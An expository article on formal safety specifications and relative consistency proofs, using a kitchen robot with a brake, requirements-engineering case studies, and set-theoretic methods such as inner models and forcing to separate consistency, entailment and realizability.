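# Formal proofs that an AI system's safety property is consistent with its specification

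## What it means for a safety property to be consistent with a specification

A formal specification is a set of statements, called axioms, that describe in a precise language how a system and its surroundings behave. A safety property is another statement in that language, that something harmful never happens. The axioms may imply the property, contradict it, or do neither. Proving that the property is consistent with the specification means proving that no contradiction follows from the axioms and the property together.

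Most proofs of this kind assume that a theory T has no contradiction and show that a theory U then has none either. Logicians call this a proof of relative consistency. The logic is the same for a hand-written controller and for an AI system whose behaviour comes from training.

"Safety" is narrower here than in everyday speech because a formal safety property covers only the harms written into it. A robot that provably never moves near people may still drop a kettle elsewhere in the kitchen and spill water on the floor.

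### A robot with a brake

In this example, a robot moves about a kitchen. Time runs in steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and at each step, each of four statements is true or false: a person is within one metre, the sensor reports an obstacle, the brake is on, the robot moves. The specification has two axioms.

- A1: when the sensor reports an obstacle, the brake is on.
- A2: when the brake is on, the robot does not move.

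The safety property S is that the robot never moves while a person is within one metre. The three statements below use t for a step and an arrow for "if … then".

- A1: for every t, Report(t) → Brake(t)
- A2: for every t, Brake(t) → not Move(t)
- S: for every t, Near(t) → not Move(t)

Working engineers write requirements in much the same form. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, translated 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress into the notation of FRET, a NASA tool that turns structured English into formulas about time. One requirement is that the robot must stop moving immediately when it loses track of the user. In the formula, "immediately" means "at the same logical step". Chakraborty and colleagues point out that satisfying the formula does not establish that a physical arm stops with no delay.

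A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. One rule derives Q from P and "if P then Q". Another derives not-P if assuming P leads to both Q and not-Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* gives a full set of such rules for first-order logic, the standard language built from "and", "or", "not", "if … then", "every" and "some". A set of statements is consistent if no statement and its negation can both be proved from it, and inconsistent otherwise.

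Axioms can be studied through proofs or through the situations in which they hold. A structure is a mathematical situation in which every axiom is true. Most textbooks call this a model, but we use "structure" to avoid confusion with trained models. For the robot, a structure is a timetable that gives a yes or no for each of the four facts at every step, such that A1 and A2 always hold. Two such structures, Seen and Missed, differ only at step 5. At every other step, nobody is near, the sensor is silent, the brake is off and the robot stands still.

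| At step 5 | Seen | Missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person within one metre | yes | yes |
| Sensor reports an obstacle | yes | no |
| Brake on | yes | no |
| Robot moves | no | yes |
| Safety property S | holds | fails |

Both timetables satisfy the axioms. An if-then statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. The sensor reports nothing in Missed, so A1 holds there.

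Axioms entail a property when it is true in every structure that satisfies them. Missed shows that A1 and A2 do not entail S, and Seen shows that they do not entail its negation. The rules of proof are sound, meaning that they never lead from truths to a falsehood, so axioms entail everything that can be proved from them. S is therefore independent of A1 and A2, which means that it can be neither proved nor refuted from them. More effort or a better theorem prover would not help, because the axioms lack a necessary fact about the sensor.

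Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, published in 1930, is the converse of soundness and the deeper result. It establishes that every consistent set of first-order statements has a structure that makes them all true. It follows that whatever the axioms entail also has a proof. The modern argument, due to Leon Henkin, adds names to the language so that every "there is something such that …" gets a named example. It then goes through all statements in order, keeps each one that causes no contradiction, and builds the structure out of the names. A set of statements is therefore consistent exactly when some structure makes them all true, so one can show that none of the infinitely many possible proofs reaches a contradiction by exhibiting a single structure. The theorem concerns the completeness of the rules of proof, and axioms may still leave statements open, as A1 and A2 do. The structure also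 need not resemble the world the axioms were meant to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the set of all first-order truths about the whole numbers has structures with far too many objects in them.

### Closing the gap, and closing it badly

Suppose the engineers add an axiom about the sensor.

- A3: the sensor reports every person within one metre as an obstacle.

Now S has a short proof.

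1. Suppose a person is within one metre at step t.
2. By A3, the sensor reports an obstacle at t.
3. By A1, the brake is on at t.
4. By A2, the robot does not move at t.
5. Nothing in lines 1 to 4 depends on which step t is, so S holds at every step.

Missed is no longer included, because A3 fails in it at step 5. The proof guarantees S only if the listed assumptions are true, and one of them is a claim about a physical device, which logic alone cannot establish.

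Replace A3 by a different axiom and S falls.

- A4: at step 5 a person is within one metre and the robot moves.

S would forbid motion at step 5, but under A4 the robot moves at that step, so A4 refutes S in one line. Axioms A1, A2 and A4 are consistent with one another, because Missed satisfies all three, but they are inconsistent with S.

Keep A1 to A4 together and the specification itself breaks. At step 5 the robot moves, by A4. A person is also near at step 5, so by A3, A1 and A2 the robot does not move. No timetable fits, and in classical logic the damage spreads to every other question. Take any statement Q at all, and assume not-Q. The contradiction about step 5 is still there, so by the rule for denying assumptions not-Q is false, and Q follows. From A1 to A4 one can prove that the brake is always on and that it is never on. One can prove S and the negation of S. (Logicians who work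 on so-called paraconsistent systems reject this inference, but standard logic has it.)

Unfortunately, the five-line proof of S is still valid, and its wording is identical to that of the good proof from A1 to A3.

*Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (Gacek, Katis and colleagues, 2015) describes an exercise from a graduate course on software architecture. Six teams of four students specified the control software of a microwave oven and used the requirements on its parts to prove three safety requirements on the whole. All six teams completed their proofs, but only one team's requirements for the parts could be implemented. Another team required the number of seconds left to fall while the oven is cooking, and to stay the same while the keypad is enabled and nobody presses a button. If the oven is cooking with its keypad enabled and nobody presses a button, the number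 would have to both fall and stay the same.

The consistency check in the students' tool did not catch the error. The check worked correctly, because the requirements are consistent. They clash only in some circumstances, and a structure that satisfies them need only contain one circumstance in which they do not clash. The check therefore shows whether the requirements can ever be met together, but not whether they always can.

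### Three claims under one phrase

People use "consistent with the specification" for at least three different claims.

Sometimes they mean that the system obeys the specification, which is a claim about a particular machine or program. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the usual formal version: an execution is an infinite sequence of states, and a property is a set of such sequences. The property holds for a program if every execution of it belongs to the set. To show that the robot obeys A1 and A2, one has to examine its code and its brake.

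Sometimes "consistent" means that the property follows from the specification, which is entailment. S follows from A1 to A3 whether or not anybody builds a robot that obeys them.

Sometimes "consistent" means only that the property does not contradict the specification. The timetable Seen is enough to prove that S does not contradict A1 and A2, because all three hold in it.

This last claim, that S does not contradict the axioms, is the weakest. If some structure satisfies the axioms and S follows from them, then S is true in that structure, so S is consistent with them. A machine that obeys the axioms and has property S also shows that the two are consistent. But consistency does not imply that S follows from the axioms, or that a machine obeying them has S. A1 and A2 are compatible with both S and its negation, so a robot that obeys them may run as in Seen or as in Missed. A proof that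 S follows from the specification therefore shows that any robot obeying the specification is safe, in the narrow sense of S, while a proof of consistency does not establish whether the robot will satisfy S.

Between non-contradiction and obedience engineers place another condition, realizability: it must be possible to build something that meets the requirements whatever the surroundings do. Gacek and colleagues define it through states from which a component can keep going for ever. Write A(s, i) for "the assumptions allow input i in state s", and G(s, i, s′) for "the requirements allow the component to answer by going to state s′". Then

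Viable(s) = for every i, if A(s, i) then there is an s′ with G(s, i, s′) and Viable(s′).

A set of requirements is realizable exactly when some permitted starting state is viable. Viability is a condition on every input i, whereas a consistency check requires only that the requirements can be satisfied for some input. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) gives the example of a component that must always output half of its input, where both are whole numbers. The requirement is consistent, because the input may be 2 and the output 1, but it is not realizable, because the input may also be 3. The same paper reports two real flight-control requirements that conflicted when two failure signals were on together. The engineers who drafted the requirements and those who formalised them had all missed the conflict.

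The same problem can arise with the kitchen robot. If we add to A1 and A2 the requirement that the robot move at step 5, the three requirements are consistent, since the sensor may be silent then. But no controller can guarantee that all three requirements hold, because a sensor report at step 5 would put the brake on.

Some tools use separate names for these claims. *Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (2022) describes a planning tool for robot missions with separate checks for consistency, refinement (whether one formula implies another) and realizability. The tool checks that the formulas are satisfiable before it tests an implication, which is a sensible guard against proofs from contradictory premises. Usage is looser elsewhere. *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (2020) compares several definitions from the literature for requirements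 that involve clocks. One definition needs only a single execution that meets the requirements. Another needs every finite execution that has not yet broken a requirement to extend to an infinite one that meets them all. Readers of a verification report therefore have to check which definition of "consistent" it uses.

If S contradicts the specification, no system can satisfy both. Checking for non-contradiction alone is worthwhile mainly because it can reveal this before a system is built. Chakraborty and colleagues found such a conflict in the requirements for their dressing robot. One requires the robot to confirm a command immediately whenever there is ambiguity or risk. Two others require it to consult several input channels before confirming if speech is incomplete or background noise is too loud. A risky situation in a noisy room can therefore require the robot both to confirm immediately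 and to consult several channels first. The researchers proposed a new wording and ran the check again, but they do not report the result and say they cannot establish whether the change resolved every conflict.

A consistency proof also rules out the opposite problem, that a system's rules make a safety requirement impossible to meet. It needs only one structure in which the rules and the requirement are all true. If the requirement is false in a second structure where the rules still hold, that structure usually shows which axiom is missing. The structure Missed differs from what the engineers wanted only in its silent sensor, which axiom A3 forbids.

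### Safety properties and response properties

Consistency with a safety property can also be trivial because, as RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* put it, "Doing nothing easily fulfills a safety property". For example, a robot that never moves satisfies A1, A2 and S, even though it is useless.

Formal work therefore pairs safety properties with properties that require progress. In Alpern and Schneider's definition, an execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the violation. S is a safety property because a single step with a person near and the robot in motion violates it irreparably. Now let R be the statement that whenever someone calls the robot, it moves at some later step. R is a response property, which means that something required eventually happens. No finite recording can show a violation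 of R, because the robot might still move after the recording ends. Tripakis (2019) makes the same distinction in *Formal Specification*. The error trace of a safety property is finite, while that of "every request must eventually receive a response" is infinite.

Adding a deadline to a requirement that something eventually happen makes it a safety property in the formal sense. If the robot must move within 30 seconds of a call, for example, a 31-second recording can show a breach. Engineers seem to prefer requirements with deadlines. Of the 117 distinct requirements that Chakraborty and colleagues had after merging duplicates, only three specify "eventually", and four more give no timing, which FRET treats as "eventually". Ten set an explicit time limit, and 44 use "immediately".

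S and R together test a specification better than S alone. They are consistent with A1 and A2, as shown by a run in which someone calls at step 2, nobody is near at step 3, and the robot moves at step 3. They become inconsistent if the specification also states that from step 3 onwards a person always stands within one metre, and that someone calls at step 4. S can still hold on its own if the robot stands still forever, and R can hold on its own if the sensor gives no signal. They cannot both hold, because R requires the robot to move after step 4 and S forbids it from doing so.

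### PA, ZFC, and the word "undecidable"

A reader can check the robot's timetables line by line, but specifications of real software involve numbers, lists and programs, which require a good deal of mathematics. The standard axioms for this mathematics are Peano arithmetic (PA) and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). PA describes the whole numbers. It has axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction: if zero has a property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every number has it. ZFC describes which sets exist, and mathematicians can carry out nearly all ordinary mathematics inside it. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, neither PA nor ZFC can prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so results about such theories usually start with "if ZFC is consistent".

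The best-known independent statement is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. It is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. Many authors would call it "undecidable", which can mislead because the word has two meanings. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, separates them. In the first sense, a single statement is undecidable if it is independent, meaning that it can be neither proved nor refuted from given axioms. In the second, a whole family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers every question in the family correctly. The standard example of the second sense is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program stops on a given input.

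A single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in the algorithmic sense, because either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Independence also does not require an undecidable family of questions. S is independent of A1 and A2, yet an algorithm for questions of this simple kind is easy to write. All three statements concern one step at a time, so the algorithm can check whether any of the sixteen combinations of the four facts at a single step makes A1 and A2 true and S false.

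Undecidability can imply independence. Suppose one program can list the axioms, and another can translate each question in a family into a statement so that a proof of the statement means "yes" and a refutation means "no". If every such statement had a proof or a refutation, an algorithm could answer any question in the family by listing all proofs from the axioms until it found one that settled the corresponding statement. No such algorithm exists for an undecidable family, so some of the statements are independent of the axioms. Poonen adds that there must be infinitely many of them, since an algorithm could handle a finite number as special cases.

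## How relative consistency is proved

Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a proof that a statement is consistent with ZFC always starts from an assumption. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory* explains, one assumes that ZFC has a model and builds from it another model in which the statement is true. Logicians have several ways of doing this, some of which closely resemble methods engineers use to check specifications.

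### Exhibiting a structure

The most direct method is to write down a structure and check every axiom in it, as with the timetable Seen. Chow (2007), in *A beginner's guide to forcing*, gives an example from algebra. A group is a set with an operation that satisfies a short list of axioms. These axioms do not imply that the order of the operation's two inputs never matters, because it does matter in some groups, such as the six ways of rearranging three cups. Starting from ABC, swapping the left pair and then the right pair gives BCA, while swapping the right pair first gives CAB. The axioms cannot refute the statement either, because order never matters in the group formed by adding hours on a clock face.

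Anyone can check the cups by hand, so this proof assumes almost nothing. But stronger theories have only infinite structures. The whole numbers satisfy PA, for example, but proving this requires a theory that can describe the set of all whole numbers. ZFC is such a theory, and it proves that PA is consistent. If PA did contain a contradiction, the derivation would be a finite list of symbols, so one could check it line by line inside ZFC and prove there that PA is inconsistent. ZFC would then prove two contradictory statements, so if ZFC is consistent, PA is too.

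The counterpart for a system specification is a finite transition system, a list of states with the permitted moves between them. A program called a solver can search for one. Two states are enough for the kitchen robot, which stands still in both. In the first, nobody is near, the sensor is silent and the brake is off. In the second, a person is near, the sensor reports an obstacle and the brake is on. Every move between the two is allowed. A1, A2 and S each concern a single step, so checking them in two states establishes them for infinitely many runs.

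In *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012), a specification permits a scenario exactly when some run satisfies both. A proof that gives such a run relies only on the small amount of mathematics needed to check it.

### Translating one theory into another

In Euclid's geometry, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the given line. In the non-Euclidean geometry that Bolyai and Lobachevsky developed in the early nineteenth century, there are at least two such lines. Eugenio Beltrami showed in 1868 that this geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. One of his constructions translates its terms into Euclidean terms that describe the inside of an ordinary circle.

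| Non-Euclidean term | Euclidean translation |
| --- | --- |
| Point | Point strictly inside the circle |
| Line | Chord of the circle, without its two ends |
| Distance from p to q | ½ ln((aq · pb) / (ap · qb)), where a and b are the ends of the chord through p and q, in the order a, p, q, b |

The distance formula makes the chords infinitely long, as the axioms require. In a circle of radius 1 with p at the centre, the translated distance from p to q is about 0.55 when q is 50% of the way to the edge, 1.47 at 90%, and 2.65 at 99%.

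To see that the new axiom about parallels holds, take a chord with ends a and b, and a point P inside the circle but off the chord. The chord through P and a meets the first chord only at a, and the chord through P and b meets it only at b. Since a and b lie on the circle itself, neither counts as a point, so at least two "lines" through P never meet the first one. The remaining axioms also become Euclidean theorems, and consistency follows in a few steps.

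1. Suppose someone derives both Q and not-Q from the non-Euclidean axioms.
2. Rewrite every line of the derivation with the dictionary.
3. Each axiom is now a statement about chords that has a Euclidean proof. Insert that proof.
4. Each use of a rule of proof is still correct, because the rules depend only on words such as "if", "not" and "every". The translation keeps these words, although "every point" now means "every point inside the circle".
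5. The result is a Euclidean proof of the translation of Q and of its negation, so Euclid's axioms are inconsistent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence and Large Cardinals* defines a theory T as interpretable in a theory U if there is a translation τ such that whenever T proves a statement φ, U proves τ(φ). If T is interpretable in U and U is consistent, then T is consistent too.

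Two theories are equiconsistent if the consistency of each implies that of the other. This is always true of theories that can be interpreted in each other, such as PA and ZFC without the axiom that an infinite set exists. To translate sets into numbers, each number is taken to stand for a set, and the positions of the 1s in its binary form give the set's members. The number 0 has no 1s, so it stands for the empty set. The number 5 is 101 in binary, with 1s in positions 0 and 2, so it stands for the set whose two members are the sets that 0 and 2 stand for.

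The engineering counterpart is a refinement mapping, which translates the states of a detailed specification into those of a more abstract one. For example, a detailed specification of the kitchen robot might give the brake pressure, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the wheel speed.

- B1: when the sensor reports an obstacle, the pressure is at least 8.
- B2: when the pressure is at least 6, the speed is zero.

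If we translate "the brake is on" as "the pressure is at least 6" and "the robot moves" as "the speed is above zero", then A1 follows from B1, and A2 from B2. The translation turns every run of the detailed specification into a run of the abstract one, so A1 and A2 are consistent if B1 and B2 are. When a specification describes permitted moves, engineers check the translation one move at a time. Each detailed starting state must map to a permitted abstract starting state, and each detailed move must map to a permitted abstract move or to no change. Some machine-checked proofs about agent software have this form.

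Anything that follows from the abstract specification also holds for the detailed one once translated. However, a statement that is only consistent with the abstract specification may contradict the detailed one. For example, the statement that the robot moves at some step is consistent with A1 and A2, but it contradicts a detailed specification that also keeps the pressure at 8 or more forever. If the detailed specification has no runs, every mapping passes the test, so one also has to find at least one run.

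### Inner models

Gödel's 1938 relative consistency proof for the continuum hypothesis uses a translation that keeps the language of set theory but applies the word "set" to fewer objects. It starts from ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, the principle that one can pick a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets.

Set theorists picture all sets as being built in stages. They start with nothing, and each new stage adds every set whose members are already present. The stages continue beyond the finite ones, and a stage with no immediate predecessor combines everything from the earlier stages. Gödel's constructible universe, called L, is built in the same stages, but each new stage adds only the sets that some formula defines in terms of the sets at the previous stage. This makes no difference at the finite stages, because a formula can list the members of a finite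 set. But at the first stage where infinite sets of whole numbers appear, there are far more sets of whole numbers than formulas, because there are only as many formulas as whole numbers. Most of these sets are therefore not added to L at that stage, although some may be added later.

The axiom of choice holds in L because every constructible set can be described by its stage, its defining formula and the earlier sets used in that formula. One can well-order these descriptions and choose from each nonempty set the member whose description comes first.

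The continuum hypothesis is harder to prove in L. Gödel proved that every constructible set of whole numbers appears at a stage with only countably many stages before it. A collection is countable if its members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. There are ℵ₁ such stages, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable size, and each adds only countably many sets, so L contains at most ℵ₁ sets of whole numbers. There are exactly as many real numbers as sets of whole numbers, so in L no size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the reals.

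Burgess (1998), in *The constructible universe*, states that if ZF is consistent, so is ZF with the added axiom that every set is constructible, and that this enlarged theory proves both the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. So if ZF is consistent, ZFC with the continuum hypothesis is too.

L is too large to be a set, so it is not a structure in the usual sense, and ZF has no general way to define truth in such a collection. The lecture notes *Relative consistency proofs* therefore use provability in ZF instead of truth in L. They replace "every set" with "every constructible set" in each axiom of the enlarged theory and prove the resulting statement in ZF. A contradiction in the enlarged theory would then translate into a contradiction in ZF, as with the chords.

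Specifications have no established counterpart to L, although engineers do restrict transition systems by deleting states. If they delete every state in which the robot moves while a person is near, the remaining system satisfies S. It also still satisfies A1 and A2, because these axioms only forbid things and deleting states cannot violate a prohibition. Many axioms of set theory, however, assert that certain sets exist, so Gödel had to prove that L contains enough sets to satisfy them. Requirements for progress raise a similar difficulty, because after the deletion the robot may reach a state with no permitted move.

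### Forcing

In 1963, Paul Cohen proved that the negation of the continuum hypothesis is also consistent with ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. His method, forcing, enlarges a structure by adding a set it lacks, whereas Gödel had narrowed the universe of sets.

The argument starts from a countable structure M that satisfies ZFC and contains all the members of each of its sets. M can be countable even though ZFC proves that there are uncountably many sets of whole numbers. This theorem is true in M as long as M contains no list of all the sets of whole numbers in M, though such a list exists outside M. Because M is countable, there are many sets of whole numbers that it lacks and that one might add.

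ℵ₂ is the next infinite size after ℵ₁. Cohen's new object amounts to a table with ℵ₂ rows (using the ℵ₂ of M) and one column for each whole number. Every cell contains 0 or 1, so each row describes the set of whole numbers whose columns have a 1 in that row. If all the rows differ, there are at least ℵ₂ sets of whole numbers. ℵ₁ then lies strictly between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the reals, so the continuum hypothesis fails.

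Adding an arbitrary table to M might produce a structure that violates ZFC because, as Chow explains, the table could encode information about the size of M that is visible only from outside M. Cohen avoided this by building the table from finite approximations, called conditions, each of which fills in finitely many cells. A collection of conditions is dense if every condition can be extended to one in the collection. A table is generic if every dense collection in M contains a condition that agrees with the table. Because M is countable, one can list its dense collections and build a generic table by extending a condition to meet each of them in turn.

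For example, the conditions that fill any particular cell are dense, because one can always fill a blank. The finished table therefore has no blanks. The conditions that make any two particular rows differ are also dense, because a condition fills only finitely many cells and so leaves a column where both rows are blank. All the rows of the finished table are therefore different.

The smallest suitable structure that contains M and the table must also satisfy ZFC. A condition forces a statement if the statement is true in the enlarged structure for every generic table that agrees with the condition. Cohen showed that one can work out inside M which conditions force which statements, and that each statement true in the enlarged structure is forced by some finite condition that agrees with the table. These two facts allow one to derive the axioms in the enlarged structure from the axioms in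 M.

Finally, one must show that the enlargement does not add a one-to-one matching between the ℵ₂ rows and a smaller set. If it did, the old ℵ₂ would no longer be ℵ₂, and the argument would fail. With these conditions, it adds no such matching, because any set of them that contradict each other pairwise is countable.

The existence of a suitable M is a stronger assumption than the consistency of ZFC. The proof can avoid it, because any derivation of a contradiction uses only finitely many axioms, and ZFC proves that a structure like M exists for any finite list of its axioms. *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022), a computer-checked proof written in the proof assistant Isabelle, keeps the stronger assumption. *A Formal Proof of the Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis* (Han and van Doorn, 2020), written in the proof assistant Lean, instead uses Boolean-valued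 models, in which statements may have values between true and false and every axiom of ZFC has the value "true". It uses forcing for both directions, so it does not need L.

Together, the results of Gödel and Cohen show that ZFC, ZFC with the continuum hypothesis, and ZFC with its negation are equiconsistent. But proving that a statement is consistent with ZFC may require an assumption much stronger than the consistency of ZFC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one such statement, PM, which is the claim that every set of real numbers in a certain large family has a well-defined length. Saharon Shelah showed that ZFC with PM proves the consistency of ZFC. If ZFC could also prove "if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC with PM", then ZFC with PM would prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. Set theorists therefore assume the consistency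 of a stronger theory, which adds to ZFC an axiom about a very large infinite set.

Forcing has no counterpart for system specifications. It changes which infinite sets exist but leaves the truth of every statement about whole numbers unchanged, so it cannot settle whether a given program halts or ever reaches a given state. The continuum hypothesis is relevant to at least one learning problem, but that problem concerns arbitrary infinite sets.

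### Conservative extension

Extending a theory means adding new words, new axioms, or both. The extension is conservative if it proves nothing in the old language that the old theory did not already prove. A conservative extension of a consistent theory is also consistent. If the extension contained a contradiction, it would prove every statement in the old language, so the old theory would prove them all too and would itself be inconsistent.

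Definitions are the simplest case. We can add the word Danger to A1 and A2, with the axiom that Danger(t) holds exactly when Near(t) and Move(t) both hold. Replacing the new word with its definition removes it from any proof. Axiom A3 about the sensor contains no new word but is not conservative over A1 and A2, because it makes S provable.

The counterpart for specifications is an auxiliary variable that records something about the run and never influences it, such as a counter of how often someone has called the robot. Every run of the old specification becomes a run of the new one once the counter's values are filled in. A safety property S that was consistent with the old specification therefore stays consistent with the new one. If the new specification proved not-S, the old one would already have proved it, because not-S doesn't mention the counter. The new variable's definition must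 have a solution, however. An axiom that the counter always equals one more than itself has none and makes the whole specification contradictory.

### Satisfiable and realizable specifications

According to *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024), the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires every requirements specification to be complete and free of contradictions.

For systems that run indefinitely, engineers often write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". X p means p holds at the next step, G p means p holds now and at every later step, and F p means p holds now or at some later step. An LTL formula is true or false of a single infinite run.

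A specification is satisfiable if some run makes it true. It is realizable if some controller that knows only the inputs so far at each step can make it true whatever inputs arrive. For example, the rule that the output is on now exactly when the input will be on at the next step is satisfiable but not realizable, because the controller can't know the next input in advance.

G (out ↔ X in)

The rule is satisfiable because it holds when the input and the output are on at every step. But no controller can enforce it. Whether the controller turns the output on or off at step 0, the input may have the opposite value at step 1, which breaks the rule.

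Here every sequence of inputs has a correct sequence of outputs, namely the inputs moved one step earlier, but the controller receives the input that determines each output one step too late. By contrast, the component that must output half of its input fails because the input 3 has no correct output. A controller that remembers one input can realize the reverse rule, that the output is on at the next step exactly when the input is on now.

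*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes a less artificial case. An arbiter must grant two processes access to a shared resource when they ask for it, and an external signal determines when the resource can be accessed. The specification is unrealizable because the signal may never come after a process sends a request. Repairing it would require adding an assumption about the signal, for instance that it always returns.

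Realizability is also much harder to check. In the 1980s, Sistla and Clarke proved that satisfiability for LTL is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can decide it using memory polynomial in the formula's length, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. All known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case. Realizability is 2EXPTIME-complete, a result that goes back to Pnueli and Rosner's work published in 1989. The worst-case time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, which is already about 4.3 billion for n = 5. A satisfiability checker needs to find only one run, which it can explore state by state, while a realizability checker has to solve a game against every possible sequence of inputs, and the transition system for that game can be doubly exponential in size.

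Tools try to reduce this computation by splitting requirements into groups. FRET does this for the dressing robot's requirements, but when Chakraborty and colleagues checked the safety and risk category, the solver stopped unexpectedly on one group and ran out of time on two more. Four other groups were unrealizable because requirements could fail at the first step. The researchers attribute this to missing assumptions about the robot's initial state.

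The communication requirements conflicted over whether the robot should confirm a command immediately or consult several input channels first. In the formulas that FRET generates, "immediately" means at the same step and "before" means at least one step earlier. The robot must therefore both confirm and not confirm at any step with both risk and incomplete speech.

The two requirements are satisfiable, because risk and incomplete speech need not occur together, but unrealizable, because the robot cannot prevent them from doing so. The speech requirement only has to hold with a probability above 0.9, and FRET ignores probabilities in this check. That probably makes no difference here, because a robot that must confirm at once cannot consult other channels first. A more serious limitation is that the researchers checked each category of requirements separately, so they would have missed a conflict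 between a safety requirement and a communication requirement.

Such checks can find other faults besides conflicts. In *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) applied a satisfiability checker to 233 social, legal and ethical rules for systems such as care robots and drones. Across nine case studies, they found 62 faults, counting both conflicts and rules that were redundant, too restrictive or insufficient. In one example, a robot must protect a patient's privacy while dressing them, but the patient is claustrophobic and insists on open curtains.

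### Rules that hold because nothing happens

The rule "every request is eventually granted", in symbols G (request → F grant), holds vacuously in any run without requests, meaning that it is true because its condition never becomes true. A specification can rule out requests in every run, and a plain satisfiability check will not detect this.

*LTLGuard* (2026) describes a tool that uses small language models to translate English requirements into LTL, and tests it on three sentences: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The first two can be satisfied together, but only by runs in which nobody makes a request, so adding the third produces a contradiction. The third sentence therefore tests for vacuity. If it contradicts the other two, the rule about granting requests is never triggered in any run that satisfies them.

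Some tools apply a weaker test. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) checks whether a rule's condition can ever hold given background facts about the domain, such as that flow rates are never negative. This would not flag the rule about granting requests, because only the other requirement rules out requests, and the test considers only background facts. The paper also checks whether a rule can fail while all the others hold. If it cannot, the rule is redundant, because it follows from the others. A redundant requirement may be clutter, but redundancy is the desired result for a safety property. Applied to S, A1, A2 and A3, this second check would report S as redundant because the other three entail it.

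A solver checks only the formulas it receives. For two wordings of the sentence that denies requests, one variant of LTLGuard translated all three sentences correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". A run then needs to satisfy only one of the three, so the solver finds no contradiction. The error was visible only because the experimenters already knew that the sentences contradicted each other.

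Repairing a conflict can also introduce vacuity. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed new wording that requires the dressing robot, whenever there is ambiguity or risk, to use several channels before confirming. This removes the conflict, but a robot that never confirms any command now satisfies all three requirements. To exclude that robot, the engineers would need a response property, for instance that every command is eventually confirmed or refused.

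## When consistency makes a safety property true

The kitchen robot can obey A1 and A2 and still break S, although S is consistent with both. But for a fully specified program, if the statement that it never does something harmful is consistent with basic arithmetic, then that statement is true. The same does not hold for the statement that the program eventually answers every request, so how useful a consistency proof is depends on the logical form of the property.

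### Bounded, "never" and "eventually"

If the text of a program p is known, anyone can check the following two statements for particular numbers n and t by running p for t steps.

- B(p, t): p performs a forbidden action within t steps.
- A(p, n, t): p answers request n within t steps.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) uses such statements to write rules for programs that an AI assistant submits for approval. They give three kinds of property.

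- Bounded: not B(p, 1000).
- "Never": for every t, not B(p, t).
- Response: for every n there is a t such that A(p, n, t).

A single run of 1,000 steps settles the bounded property. The "never" property contains one unbounded "for every", a form logicians call Π₁. The response property contains a "for every" followed by a "there is", which they call Π₂.

The "never" form also covers programs that take inputs. The statement "for every input and every t, no harm within t steps" needs only one "for every", because a single number can encode both the input and t.

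Many mathematical conjectures also have this form. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) points out that any Π₁ statement is equivalent to the claim that some Turing machine never halts. (A Turing machine is a minimal computer with a finite table of states and an unlimited tape.) Researchers have built a 744-state machine that never halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, is true.

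### The theorem and its proof

Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let φ be the statement that p never performs a forbidden action. If φ is consistent with T, then φ is true.

1. Suppose φ is false. Then p performs a forbidden action at some particular step, say step 4,017.
2. The run up to that step is a finite list of memory contents, each of which follows from the one before by the rules of the program.
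3. Checking the list takes only calculations with particular whole numbers, and basic arithmetic proves every correct calculation of this kind. So T proves that p performs a forbidden action at step 4,017.
4. T therefore proves not-φ, and T together with φ is contradictory.
5. So if T together with φ is not contradictory, φ is true.

Logicians call the fact in line 3 Σ₁-completeness. It holds for theories much weaker than PA, including some without induction. The other axioms of T may even be false, because the proof only requires that T can derive each step of a finite run.

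A "never" statement that is independent of T must therefore be true. For example, a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is independent of PA would also prove the Riemann hypothesis. The continuum hypothesis is not a statement about a program, and its independence from ZFC leaves open whether it is true.

The theorem does not apply to the robot's property S, because A1 and A2 do not determine what the robot does. In the timetable Missed, the robot moves at step 5 with a person nearby, but A1 and A2 do not prove that it moves then, so line 3 fails. To use the theorem, engineers would have to put the robot's whole control program into the specification and state the property for every possible sequence of sensor readings. A violation would then be a finite sequence of readings, which T could replay. The property would be about what the program orders in response to sensor readings, and axiom A3,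 about the sensor itself, would remain an assumption.

### What the consistency proof costs

Suppose a theory U proves that φ is consistent with T. The five-line argument needs only elementary reasoning about finite runs, so it can normally be formalized in U, and U then proves φ itself. For "never" properties, a consistency proof therefore also establishes safety, and is no easier to obtain than a safety proof.

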